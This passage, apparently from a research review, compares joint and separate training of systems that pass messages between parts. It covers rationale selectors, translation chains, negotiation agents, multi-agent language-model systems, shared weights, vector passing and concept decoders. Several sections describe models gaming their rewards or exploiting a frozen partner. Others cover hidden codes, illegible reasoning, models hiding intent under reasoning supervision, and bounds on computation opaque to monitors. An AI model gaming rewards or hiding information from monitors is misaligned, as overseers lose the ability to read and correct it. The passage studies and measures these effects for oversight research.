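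Suppose the support model happens to give the most weight to a full stop in 70% of positive reviews and to a comma in the other 30%, with the shares reversed for negative reviews. If the extractor passes on only that mark, the final predictor can be right 70% of the time, and the mark carries about 0.12 bits of information about the label. Joint training would reward the selector for raising the 70% toward 100%, but training in FRESH does not.

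Jethani and colleagues describe the same weakness in an evaluation method called ROAR, which retrains a model on the selected features. If a selection encodes the label, the retrained model can learn to decode it. The last stage of FRESH retrains a model in the same way.

FRESH is "faithful" in the narrower sense that the predictor used no text except the extracted words. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't readily explain why the extractor selected those words.

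The human study of FRESH gives some indirect evidence about codes, because people can't read a code they haven't learned. Annotators guessed the label from the selections for 100 documents per dataset. When the selections were unbroken passages from film reviews, annotators were right 92% of the time for FRESH, 88% for the joint system and 84% for random passages. The FRESH predictor scored 0.94 on the same task, so a hidden code can't have added much. The joint predictor scored 0.83 on unbroken passages, which also gives no sign of a code. On the questions about a passage, annotators were right 69% of the time with FRESH selections and 65% with random ones.

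A selector could still mislead people by quoting the only favorable sentence in a review it has classified as positive. A better test for learned codes would be to give FRESH selections to an evaluator trained on random selections, as Jethani and colleagues did with images. Detecting selective quotation would require comparing the selections with the text people mark as the reason. Jain and colleagues added such marks to the extractor's training, which raised accuracy slightly on the medical abstracts but not on the passages.

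### Work since 2024

The comparison between FRESH and joint training dates from 2020, and no one seems to have repeated it with current language models. Newer work mostly tries to repair joint training, and *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) still presents the joint training objective as the standard one. One exception, *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* (Ruggeri and Signorelli, 2024), searches for a selector with a genetic algorithm and trains the predictor separately. It reports better results than several competing methods on one synthetic and one real benchmark.

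In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) studied how a code between selector and predictor starts. They trained a selector to pick about 10% of each beer review without rewarding it for accuracy, so its choices were effectively random. A predictor trained on these fragments still reached about 95% accuracy, apparently on the training reviews, but did much worse on new ones. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% accuracy on the same fragments.

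They conclude that the predictor had learned from meaningless patterns. The 58% probably understates what the fragments contain, because that predictor had never trained on fragments. In the beer experiments of Yu and colleagues (2019), a classifier trained on a random 10% of the words reached 65.7%, though that was for appearance rather than smell. The rest of the 95% looks like memorisation. In joint training, however, the selector can turn a chance pattern that the predictor has memorised into a real code for the label, by choosing words that repeat the pattern. Liu and colleagues show one review, which they call cherry-picked, where a jointly trained selector chose only a full stop for a positive rating.

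One remedy is to train an attacker to find words that push the predictor toward the wrong label. The predictor then learns to give both labels equal probability when it receives those words. For example, if the predictor treats a full stop as a sign that a review is positive, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review, and the predictor learns to ignore it.

Liu and colleagues tested this on small recurrent networks, BERT and networks for graph data. They report results comparable to or better than those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards. Larger pretrained models don't always select better words. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) describes earlier systems built on such models as producing worse rationales than small recurrent networks.

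## Language drift when models are trained through a text message

Unlike a selector, which can only pick words that are already in the document, a model that writes its own message can use any words. When training rewards it for a second model's success, those words can lose their ordinary meaning, which researchers call language drift.

### How a reward reaches a model that writes text

Take the pair of models described at the start, in which an encoder summarises a medical record and a head answers a question from the summary alone. Write x for the record, m for the summary and p(m|x) for the probability that the encoder writes m. The reward R(m) might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is the sum of p(m|x)R(m) over all possible summaries. Because the slope of p equals p times the slope of log p, the slope of the average reward is

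∇E[R(m)] = E[ R(m) ∇ log p(m|x) ]

This is the score-function gradient, also known as REINFORCE. The training program estimates it by sampling summaries and running the head on each, then makes each summary more probable in proportion to its reward. It usually subtracts the average reward first, so summaries with below-average rewards become less probable.

This formula doesn't include what the summary means to a reader. The reward depends on the head's answer, and the other factor depends only on the encoder's weights. Suppose the encoder writes "the bone is intact" or "no fracture seen" with equal probability, and the head then answers correctly 90% and 70% of the time, respectively. The slope of the expected reward with respect to the first wording's logit is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7), or 0.05, so training makes the first wording more common. The slope would be the same if the first wording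 were "the bone is purple" and the head still answered correctly 90% of the time.

The ordinary meanings of words can influence the encoder only through the head. A frozen head that learned from human-written summaries will usually do best with summaries that use words normally. A head that is still learning can adapt to other uses. For example, if the encoder and the head both swapped the meanings of "left" and "right", every reward would stay the same.

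### The penalty for departing from a reference model

To keep the text ordinary, developers often subtract a penalty for departing from a reference language model, typically a frozen copy of the encoder from before the reward training:

objective = E[R(m)] − β × KL, where KL = E[ log p(m|x) − log p_ref(m|x) ]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the encoder and the reference give every message the same probability, and it grows as the encoder assigns more probability to messages that are less likely under the reference.

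Raising β, like raising λ (the weight on the concept loss), ties the intermediate more tightly to its stated meaning. But the concept loss compares each score with the true value for that photograph, while this penalty depends on how probable the message is under the reference model. If the reference model gives "left lung" and "right lung" equal probability in a summary, the penalty is the same whether or not the summary names the correct lung.

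The penalty puts a price on information carried by the choice of wording. Suppose the reference gives two wordings of the same fact equal probability for every record. An encoder that always uses one wording for half of the records and the other wording for the rest gives its chosen wording a probability of 1, where the reference gives it 0.5. The cost is

β × ln(1/0.5) = β ln 2 ≈ 0.69β

and the wording can convey one bit about the record. This assumes that the two halves are equally common, that the head has learned which wording goes with which half, and that the rest of the summary is unaffected. If the reference preferred one wording 90% to 10%, the same bit would cost about 1.2β on average, so ln 2 is the lowest price for a full bit when the reference treats both halves alike.

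If the reward is the log-probability of the correct answer, a bit can add at most ln 2 to it, so conveying the bit is worth the penalty only when β is below 1. Using the favoured wording only 60% of the time doesn't change this threshold, because it incurs a penalty of 0.02β and conveys 0.02 nats. Random sampling of words acts like the noise in the minimal concept bottleneck model, where a strong enough penalty also outweighed the benefit of leakage.

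With a reward of 1 or 0 for right and wrong answers, a weak habit can pay at any β. Suppose the head would otherwise be guessing between two answers. Using the favoured wording 60% of the time raises its accuracy from 50% to 60%, a gain of 0.1 for a cost of 0.02β. The best habit for the encoder is to use the favoured wording with probability

1/(1 + e^(−1/β))

which is 73% when β is 1 and 52.5% when β is 10. Raising β weakens the habit but never removes it, just as raising λ shrinks the gap between concept scores.

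### Translating from French to German through English

Translation is convenient for measuring drift because the intermediate message can be compared with a human translation. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) chained a French-to-English model, the encoder, to an English-to-German model, the head. They trained each model separately on transcripts of talks, then trained the two together on image captions, using only the French and German versions. The encoder's reward was the log-probability that the head assigned to the correct German caption, and the head learned from the encoder's English by ordinary gradient descent.

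They also tested two constraints on the English. One added the English sentence's log-probability under a separate language model to the reward. The other added a score for how well the sentence matched the captioned image. The table gives BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely a text matches the wording of a human translation:

| Training on the captions | English in between | German |
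|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Head only, encoder frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, no constraint | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, image constraint | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, language-model constraint | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| Both, both constraints | 24.75 | 28.08 |

Training only the head, which is sequential training, achieved about 6 of the 8 points that unconstrained joint training gained in German. The other 2 points came with a loss of nearly 15 points in the English.

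With both constraints, the English recovered most of its score and the German improved further, so drift wasn't necessary for good German. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the constraints, because the language model was trained partly on image captions, which neither translator had seen in English. A language model trained only on Wikipedia text still raised the English to 21.63 and the German to 26.88.

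BLEU measures departure from normal English rather than leakage. Much of the drop in BLEU came from lost grammar. When the human translation of a held-out talk contained "to", the unconstrained encoder produced it 22% of the time, compared with 62% under both constraints. For nouns, the figures were 38% and 43%. The unconstrained encoder also repeated words, and Lee and colleagues had to limit the length of its messages to that of the French sentence.

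Some words changed meaning. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the unconstrained encoder wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table", and the head correctly translated this as an older man looking at the table. One model used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human English had "child". No training text linked the two words, so the models must have developed this use while training together. Similarly, the digit encoders used the value 0 for images of a 4.

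With only the language-model constraint, some words still took on new meanings in this way, though to a lesser extent, and the messages contained many quotation marks, which are common in the language model's training text but rare in captions. Lee and colleagues found no such changes in meaning in the model that also had the image constraint. The image score depends on what the sentence describes, so it resembles a concept loss more closely than the language model's penalty on unlikely English does.

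### Negotiating with a fixed partner

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained models to divide books, hats and balls by exchanging messages. Each side valued the items differently and couldn't see the other's values. The researchers first trained a model to imitate 5,808 conversations between people, then used the score-function gradient to improve its results in conversations with a frozen copy of the imitation model. They kept the partner frozen because updating both models made their messages diverge from human language. They also made one update on the human conversations after every four updates from rewards.

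These measures kept the drift small. The model's perplexity on human messages, roughly the number of equally likely words it chooses between at each point, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues don't report measurements for a run in which both models changed, so it's unclear how much of this stability came from the frozen partner and how much from the human conversations.

The trained negotiator scored 7.1 out of 10 against the imitation model, which scored 4.2. Two imitation models negotiating with each other had scored 5.4 and 5.5. But against people, the trained negotiator scored 4.3, less than the imitation model's 4.7, because people walked away from more of its conversations without a deal.

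A frozen partner can still influence how a model uses words. A version that also planned ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that in the human conversations these phrases usually came at the end, when the partner rarely bargained any further. A partner trained on those conversations would therefore tend to accept what followed. A model can thus exploit a frozen partner's existing associations, as in the frozen-head remedy for concept models.

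### Seeded iterated learning

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, tried to get the German gains of joint training without letting the task gradient reach the final encoder directly. They used the same translation game and repeated these steps:

1. Copy both models and train the copies together on the German captions for 4,000 steps.
2. Have the copied encoder translate French captions into English, and train the original encoder to imitate those sentences for 200 steps.
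3. Freeze the original encoder and train the original head on its English for 300 steps.

The task therefore shapes the original encoder only through the copy's sentences. The researchers kept the imitation short so that the encoder would learn regular patterns without memorising the copy's oddities. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned higher probability to the encoder's English after imitation than to the copy's English.

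They compared the method with joint training that also includes a loss on human translations. The weight α on that loss is closer to λ than β is, because the human translations say what each sentence should mean:

| Method | English in between | German |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the captions | 29.39 | 15.68 |
| Head only, encoder frozen | 29.39 | 22.02 |
| Joint, no constraint | 14.5 | 27.11 |
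| Joint with human translations, α = 0.1 | 19.16 | 27.43 |
| Joint with human translations, α = 1 | 29.73 | 27.35 |
| Joint with human translations, α = 5 | 30.84 | 24.64 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.29 |

Freezing the encoder lowered the German score by about 5 points here, a larger drop than in the earlier experiment. Lu and colleagues passed an approximate gradient through the word choices instead of using a reward, which may have made their joint training more effective.

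Seeded iterated learning produced the best German and kept the English at its starting level. But it led joint training with α at 1 by only about 1 point, and when 22 people compared translations from the two methods, their slight preference for seeded iterated learning could have been due to chance. They clearly liked unconstrained joint training least.

In another test, the researchers stopped the copying and imitation after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary joint training. Each time, the English score soon fell sharply while the German score kept rising. A long period of good English therefore did not prevent later drift under ordinary joint training.

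They also tried a KL penalty with β at 0.1, using a language model of English captions as the reference. It did worse than no penalty on both languages. The penalty can be written as

KL = −H(P) − E[log Q]

where P is the encoder's distribution over messages and Q is the reference's. Minimising it favours messages that the reference finds likely, but also favours variety, since it raises the entropy H(P). Lu and colleagues blame the push for variety, and removing that term made the results better than with no penalty. Their reference never saw the French sentence, so this result says little about a reference that writes from the same input as the encoder.

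*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, a 2020 follow-up by Lu, Singhal and colleagues, reports that both approaches have weaknesses over longer training. Joint training with human translations can collapse late in training, and seeded iterated learning makes the model assign lower probability to human text. The paper combines the two methods.

### Tests with newer language models

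These experiments all used small recurrent networks. The translators had a single layer of 256 units and wrote imperfect English even before joint training. A modern language model starts with a far better command of English, which might make it less prone to drift or give it more ways to vary a message.

The closest recent test involves one model instead of two. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before answering and are rewarded only for a correct final answer. The same network writes and reads this intermediate text, so the encoder and head share all their weights and must change together.

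Drift here means the average KL divergence between the human and model distributions over reasoning and answers. The first theorem shows that training on the final reward alone allows unlimited drift, because the reward does not constrain the reasoning text. Another shows that training on written solutions limits drift, because the model has to keep matching a fixed body of text. Neither theorem establishes how much drift will occur in practice.

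The third theorem is that for any limit on drift, a looser limit allows a higher reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that preventing drift must reduce performance. But their definition of drift also includes changes in the final answers. Suppose people answer a hard question correctly half the time, and a model writes exactly the reasoning that people write but gets the answer right 99% of the time. Its drift is about 1.6 nats. If it improves until it is wrong only once in a million times, its drift rises to about 6.2 nats, although the reasoning is still the same. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the theorem can hold without any change in the reasoning, and argue that the same text then has a different meaning. The theorem doesn't show that better answers require less readable text, and Sullivan and Koller haven't yet tested it experimentally.

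Their experiments do measure readability. They trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems, using either the final reward or written solutions. Other language models then read the first part of each solution, without the question, and guessed the answer it was heading towards. An overall score compares the two kinds of training, and is negative when the reward-trained model's text was harder to follow:

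| Model | Best versions | Versions with similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Qwen could already solve many of the problems before training, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after its answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn more. Sullivan and Koller take this as evidence that drift arises when the task is new to the model, though the pattern comes from only three models and one dataset. The measure is also indirect, because a solution with its calculations at the end would score badly even if every word had its normal meaning.

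They then had models from different training runs read each other's solutions. For Llama and Gemma, reward-trained models interpreted one another's solutions less well than models trained on written solutions did, so the language seems to have drifted differently in each run. By contrast, the jointly trained bird models started from the same pretrained network, and their heads could read each other's concepts.

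Sullivan and Koller cite earlier reports on larger models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and penalizing the mixing improved readability but lowered performance. In another study, removing illegible passages from the reasoning of frontier models considerably reduced their performance, which suggests the models were using those passages.

These results concern a model writing for itself. Two separate models share no weights through which to adjust to each other, so the effect may differ in size in current systems of several language models.

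### When a text intermediate stays understandable

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure how much computation a model can do between points that people can read. To apply the measure, they have to decide which intermediates count as readable, and they propose two conditions:

- Training directly pushes the intermediate to imitate human-written text or to look good to human judges.
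- Other training incentives on the intermediate are weak, and ideally absent. Incentives that work against natural language are worse than ones that merely have nothing to do with it.

The reasoning of a model trained only to imitate text and follow instructions meets both conditions. For a model with further training on task success, the second condition is a matter of degree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect such reasoning to remain readable for now, because pretraining has shaped it more than the rewards have, but they warn that much more reward training could change this. Internal activations fail the first condition. Vectors that a model passes to itself in place of words also fail it if training rewards only their usefulness.

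The translation experiments broadly support these conditions. The frozen encoder met both and continued to produce English. The unconstrained joint encoder had earlier learned to imitate human English, but nothing kept it doing so while training on the task changed it. Drift followed whenever seeded iterated learning stopped, which suggests that the first condition has to hold throughout training. None of the experiments shows how strong a task incentive must be to make text unreadable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't give a threshold.

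They treat the conditions as reasons to expect readable text, not as a guarantee. Where there are task incentives, they recommend a test from earlier work, which is to replace the intermediate text with a paraphrase that means the same to a person and see whether performance falls. Some light training on paraphrased text should come first, since unfamiliar wording can reduce performance for harmless reasons.

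The test can reveal both extra information and changed meanings. In the example of two equally likely wordings, a paraphraser that chose between them at random would remove the whole bit encoded in the choice of wording. If "punk" had come to mean "child", a paraphrase such as "young rebel" would probably lead the German translator to describe the wrong person.

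## Language-model systems trained together or in separate parts

Newer systems usually chain general-purpose language models, unlike the translation and negotiation experiments. For example, one model plans, another searches or writes code, and a third gives the answer. The models pass text to each other, so training can again change what the text means. But independent training, as used for the bird models, is rarely possible, because nobody has a collection of correct plans or notes that both the writing model and the reading model could learn from. "Separate" therefore usually means that developers leave the models unchanged, train each one alone on the whole task, or train one to imitate a stronger model.

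### Frozen models joined by prompts

In the simplest systems, the models are not trained to work together. Each model's prompt contains a description of its role and the other models' outputs.

*Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared single copies of Qwen3, a family of open language models, with pairs of copies, without changing any weights. One task was to find a path through a 10 × 10 grid. In each pair, one copy worked with tools such as code, and the other checked the results and chose the moves. With the 8-billion-parameter version, success rose from 12% for a single copy to 71% for the pair. With the 1.7-billion-parameter version, it rose only from 5% to 10%.

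Frozen models can't develop a new code with each other, because neither learns from the other's success. They may still share wording patterns from earlier training.

### One trained part among frozen ones

*In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentFlow, a system with four parts. A planner chooses the next step and a tool, an executor runs the tool, a verifier decides whether the system has enough information, and a generator writes the final answer. A text memory records what has happened so far. All four parts were copies of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and training changed only the planner.

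Training ran the whole system eight times on each question. A language model judged the final answers, giving each run a reward of 1 or 0, and the planner learned by comparing each run with the average of its group. Suppose two of the eight runs succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the weight on a successful run is

(1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ 1.7

and the weight on a failed run is about −0.6. Every planning step in a run gets the same weight, whatever it contributed, so training reinforces an odd phrase in a successful run along with the useful steps. Phrases that make no difference should gain about as often as they lose over many runs, and a KL penalty also keeps the planner close to the original model.

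The table gives the average accuracy over six benchmarks with different planners. The other three parts stayed the same.

| Planner | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, untrained | 38.5% |
| GPT-4o, a stronger model, untrained | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5, trained to imitate GPT-4o's runs | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5, trained inside the system | 55.7% |

The imitating planner did much worse than the untrained one. Li and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which rewards matching GPT-4o's text token by token, regardless of whether the run succeeds. But a planner that had imitated GPT-4o well should have come close to 44.3%, so this failure is weak evidence against separate training in general. The frozen GPT-4o planner is a better comparison, and the planner trained inside the system beat it by 11.4 points.

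Some of what the planner learned is visible in its tool calls. On a set of medical questions, Google searches fell from 66.2% of those calls to 10.9%, while Wikipedia searches rose from none to 59.8%. The planner can choose better tools without any hidden information in the messages.

However, the reward also allows a kind of leakage. The planner reads the question, so it could work out the answer and write an instruction such as "Confirm that the total is 42". This instruction passes on the answer, when it should only state what to do next. The reward favours such instructions whenever the planner's answer is right.

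The planner's three partners, like a frozen head, can't learn a new code. But they are copies of the model the planner started from, so the planner might learn phrases that influence this particular model in unusual ways. Li and colleagues repeated the training with a smaller Qwen2.5 model, but they replaced all four parts at once, so this didn't test whether the trained planner's instructions work with other models. Pairing it with partners from a different model family would test that.

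### Prompts and weights tuned in turn

*Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025) uses DSPy, a library for building programs out of language-model calls. The programmer names each field that one module passes to the next, such as a search query or a list of key facts. The name gives the field a stated meaning, much as the label "black wings" does for a concept score. A module's reasoning is not passed to other modules.

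Tuning these programs took two steps. A prompt optimiser tried different instructions and examples for all the modules and kept the combination with the best final score. Then, with the prompts fixed, a method called mmGRPO updated the model's weights. It ran the program 12 times on each input, compared the same module's outputs across runs, and credited each output with the final score of its run.

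Two of their three programs had more than one module. These are the average scores for those two programs, taken over two language models of about 8 billion parameters:

| What changed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.7 |
| Prompts | 73.7 |
| Weights | 74.6 |
| Prompts, then weights | 76.9 |

The experiments don't include modules trained separately, so they can't show how much of the gain came from tuning the modules together.

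Prompt optimisation is also a form of joint training, since the final score affects what the first module writes. But it produces instructions and examples that anyone can read, whereas a change in the weights has to be inferred from the model's behaviour.

One of the programs checks claims by searching Wikipedia four times. One module writes the queries and another keeps notes in a field called "key_facts". Given the claim that a sports field was named after the American football player Eli Manning, the untrained program listed it as a key fact, although no search result had confirmed it. After training, the program instead noted that the search results didn't mention it.

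The field now shows the query writer which facts are still unconfirmed. This is leakage by the definition used for concept scores, but the information is in plain English, and renaming the field would remove the mismatch. By contrast, nobody can tell what a wing score of 0.85 adds to "yes" by reading it.

Training also changed the queries. For a claim about the host of a television show who had voiced a character called Backson, the trained module wrote a query that included "Huell Howser" and "Winnie the Pooh", neither of which appears in the claim. The query was meant to ask for missing information but already contained a likely answer. The model may have found the names in earlier search results or remembered them from its original training. Because the fixed search engine compared the query with short passages, a string of probable names could work better than a well-formed question.

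Ziems and colleagues picked these examples from cases where training had improved the result, and they don't estimate how common such changes are.

Their other program with several modules rewrites a private request before sending it to an outside model, and its score drops if this intermediate message contains private details. With mmGRPO, the score rose from about 77 to 84. The score combines privacy with answer quality, so it's unclear how much each improved. A penalty like this discourages one kind of surplus information, but the task reward can still shape the rest of the message.

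### All parts trained on a shared reward

Zhao and colleagues made the most direct comparison between training language models together and apart. They used the path-planning task and the 1.7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| None, single model | 5.0% |
| Tool agent trained and tested alone | 11.0% |
| Its partner trained and tested alone | 14.5% |
| Both trained alone, then combined | 16.0% |
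| Both trained together | 96.0% |
| Both trained together, then given each other's roles | 6.0% |

The 80-point advantage of joint training is far larger than any in the concept-model comparisons, but it includes the benefit of learning to use messages at all as well as the benefit of adapting to a partner. The agents trained alone never received a partner's messages, so they couldn't learn to use them, however clear they were. Sequential training, starting with the tool agent, would have given a fairer comparison.

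The advantage also depends on the model. With the 8-billion-parameter version, the untrained pair already reached 71%, and joint training raised this to 96%.

When the two jointly trained models exchanged roles, success fell to 6%. They had clearly specialised, but this doesn't show that they had developed a private code, because a model that is good at writing programs may simply be bad at checking routes. A test closer to the 2023 study of bird models would train two pairs separately and combine the tool agent from one pair with the partner from the other.

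The rewards in *Stronger-MAS* also tie some messages to their stated meaning. In the coding tasks, one agent writes a program and the other writes tests for it. Each agent's reward is

reward = α × team reward + own reward

with α set to 1. The team reward is the share of a trusted set of tests that the program passes. The tester's own reward depends on how many of its tests a known correct program passes. This works somewhat like a concept loss, because a test is supposed to be something that correct code passes. It leaves a gap, though, since a test that *every* program passes also earns the full reward.

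As printed, the training algorithm seems to score each message before the partner replies. If so, the tester gets no reward for how a test affects the programmer's next attempt, and it has little incentive to develop a private code for signaling to the programmer. AgentFlow rewards every planning step based on the final result, which gives its planner a stronger incentive to influence what its partners do.

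*Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) studies a system in which a main agent hands out tasks to other agents that use tools. Training all the agents together gave better results than training only the main agent, and both did better than a single agent. This is closer to a comparison of joint and sequential training, because the main agent, when trained alone, could still learn to work with the other agents, which stayed fixed.

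Training with a shared reward can also raise a score without improving the text in the intended way. In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two models to summarise Reddit posts, one writing a short summary and the other a longer one. They set the KL penalty to zero so that the models could move further from their starting point.

The reward combined suitable lengths for the two summaries, overlap in their vocabulary, and the number of transition words. None of these compares the summaries with the post, so two texts about something else could receive the full reward.

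Joint training raised the pair's total score from 23.2% before training to 94.5%. Most of the improvement came from the length score, which rose from 25.9% to 98.7%. The vocabulary score was already 98.3% before training and fell slightly. Liu and colleagues compared their models only with untrained ones, so the results do not show whether joint training was necessary. Teaching each model a target length separately might have worked nearly as well.

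The two summarisers never read each other's text, so they could not use it to pass coded messages. They could still learn habits that suited the shared reward, such as using the same stock phrases.

### What the experiments checked about the messages

Researchers measured the accuracy of these systems much more carefully than the meaning of their messages:

| System | Closest comparison with separate training | Gain from joint training | What the researchers checked in the text |
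|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | GPT-4o planner, untrained | 11.4 points | How often the planner chose each tool |
| mmGRPO | None | Unknown | A few selected queries and notes |
| *Stronger-MAS*, 1.7 billion parameters | Agents trained alone, then combined | 80 points | The agents' dialogues, by reading them |
| Reddit summaries | None | Unknown | Length, vocabulary and transition words |

Zhao and colleagues read the dialogues and reported that the tool agent wrote standard search algorithms while its partner interpreted the results and corrected the final moves. This suggests the messages were still understandable, but a reader could miss information carried by the choice of words.

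None of the main experiments in the table paraphrased the messages to see whether accuracy fell, or passed them to a reader that had not trained with the writer. How much leakage joint training causes in these systems remains unmeasured.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest another test that would suit such systems. If people understand an intermediate, they should be able to answer questions about the model's reasoning from it alone. For the Wikipedia program, a person could read the notes and list the facts that still need checking. If the trained query writer consistently searched for other facts, the notes might contain information that the person had missed. The query writer might also just be ignoring the notes, which further tests would have to rule out.

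### How shared weights spread the effects of training

So far, one component has influenced another through the messages they exchange. When the components share weights, training one also changes the other directly.

The components of language-model systems are often trained together. The most familiar case is a model that writes out its reasoning and then an answer. Ziems and colleagues trained a single set of added weights for all the modules in a program. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes a design in which one model acts as both planner and worker and learns both roles from the same runs.

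Let x be the question, m the reasoning and a the answer. Write A for how much better the answer scored than average. Training changes the weights in the direction

A × [ ∇ log p(m|x) + ∇ log p(a|x,m) ]

The first term, the score-function gradient, makes the reasoning more likely if it led to a good answer. It is the source of the language drift described earlier. The second term makes the answer more likely given the reasoning.

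If separate networks write the reasoning and the answer, the first term changes only the reasoning network and the second changes only the answering network. If one network writes both, the two terms act on the same weights, so the second could still change how the model reasons even if developers dropped the first.

Suppose a model uses metric units half the time in both its reasoning and its answers. The logit for metric units in the reasoning is the sum of a shared weight and a reasoning-specific weight, and the logit in the answers is the sum of the same shared weight and an answer-specific weight. All three weights start at zero. Training on the answers alone then raises the use of metric units in the answers to 90%, which requires a logit of 2.2. If the shared weight and the answer-specific weight each supply half of this, the logit for the reasoning rises to 1.1. The reasoning then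 uses metric units 75% of the time, even though nobody graded it and using metric units there didn't help with the answers.

In a real network, this effect can be incomplete, and its size depends on how much the two kinds of text have in common. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examined 14 models and found that three of them, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning before writing coherent answers. The same weights produced both, so sharing weights doesn't force the reasoning to be as readable as the answer. The surrounding text indicates whether the model is writing reasoning or an answer, so the model can learn different habits for each.

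Developers who want a model's reasoning to stay informative therefore have to consider the effects of grading both the reasoning and the answer. OpenAI warns that strong, direct supervision of a model's reasoning can lead the model to hide its intent while continuing to misbehave. This is compatible with the view of Brown-Cohen and colleagues that training text to look good to people is a reason to expect it to be readable, because readable text can still leave out what matters. Keeping graders away from the reasoning removes the direct pressure on how it looks, but grading the answers can still affect the reasoning if the model uses the same weights for both.

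Using separate weights doesn't necessarily lower accuracy. Zhao and colleagues trained their pairs with shared weights and with separate weights. With the smaller model, separate weights did better on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, at 24.0% against 20.9%. Shared weights did better on a set of olympiad mathematics problems, at 39.6% against 35.2%. They suggest that writing programs and writing tests are quite different skills, whereas the two mathematics roles overlap, so each role could benefit from the other's training data. They didn't measure whether sharing weights changed what the messages meant.

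### Passing vectors instead of words

Models can also pass each other vectors from their internal calculations. Some proposals apply this idea to a single model, which feeds its final internal vector back in as the next input after each step of reasoning, without first choosing a word.

A vector can hold far more information than a word. Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used open model, has internal vectors of 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits per number can hold up to 65,536 bits. Choosing one token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 conveys at most 17 bits. The gradient can also pass directly back through a vector, as it does through a soft concept score.

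Vectors also allow longer calculations between the points where people can read what a system is doing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this length by "opaque serial depth", the longest chain of simple operations from one readable point to the next. Operations that can run side by side count as one step. Adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because two pairs can be added at the same time and then the two sums added together.

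For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they calculated an upper bound of

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the longest text the model accepts, this comes to 11,662. The count starts again with every word the model writes, as long as the words are readable.

If unreadable vectors replace the words, the count continues from one step to the next, and a hundred steps would raise the bound to roughly 1.2 million. If two such models exchange a text message, the longest hidden chain is no longer than it is in one of them, but exchanging an unreadable vector joins the two chains and doubles the bound to 23,324.

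These figures are upper limits on how much hidden calculation is possible and don't show how much takes place. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open whether vectors used for reasoning must count as unreadable. The logit lens, which converts an internal vector into the words the model would produce if it had to write at that point, might reveal what some of the vectors mean.

### Concepts that get their meanings after training

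*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to explain what happens inside another language model, the subject. An encoder reads the subject's internal vectors and produces a short list of concepts, and a decoder answers questions about the subject from that list alone. Huang, Choi and colleagues trained the two components together through vectors, but forced the information through the list.

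The subject was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each token, the encoder computes

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b)

Here a is the subject's internal vector. The encoder scores it on 32,768 possible concepts, and TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The last matrix, W_emb, turns the remaining scores into a vector that the decoder can use. The decoder is a copy of the subject with a small number of added weights.

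Huang and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder jointly on 48-token passages of web text. The encoder received the subject's vectors for the middle 16 tokens, and the decoder had to predict the last 16. They then switched to sequential training, freezing the encoder and training the decoder to answer questions.

The concepts never had labels, so in the terms used for concept models, λ was 0. After training, an automated system collected the passages where each concept was strongest and wrote a description of what they had in common. To score a description, another model used it to predict how strong the concept would be on new passages.

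The list is short enough to read, but choosing 16 concepts out of 32,768 can convey about 196 bits per token, more than the 112 bits that the full list of yes-or-no bird attributes can hold. The encoder also passes on the strength of each concept as a real number, so the list can leak information in the same way as soft concept scores.

To test separate training, Huang and colleagues replaced the encoder with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a list of concepts from which it can reconstruct the subject's vectors, and kept it frozen while they trained the decoder. The decoder then did poorly at inferring what the subject had assumed about a user, such as their gender. With the jointly trained encoder and enough training data, the decoder did about as well as one that received the subject's full vectors.

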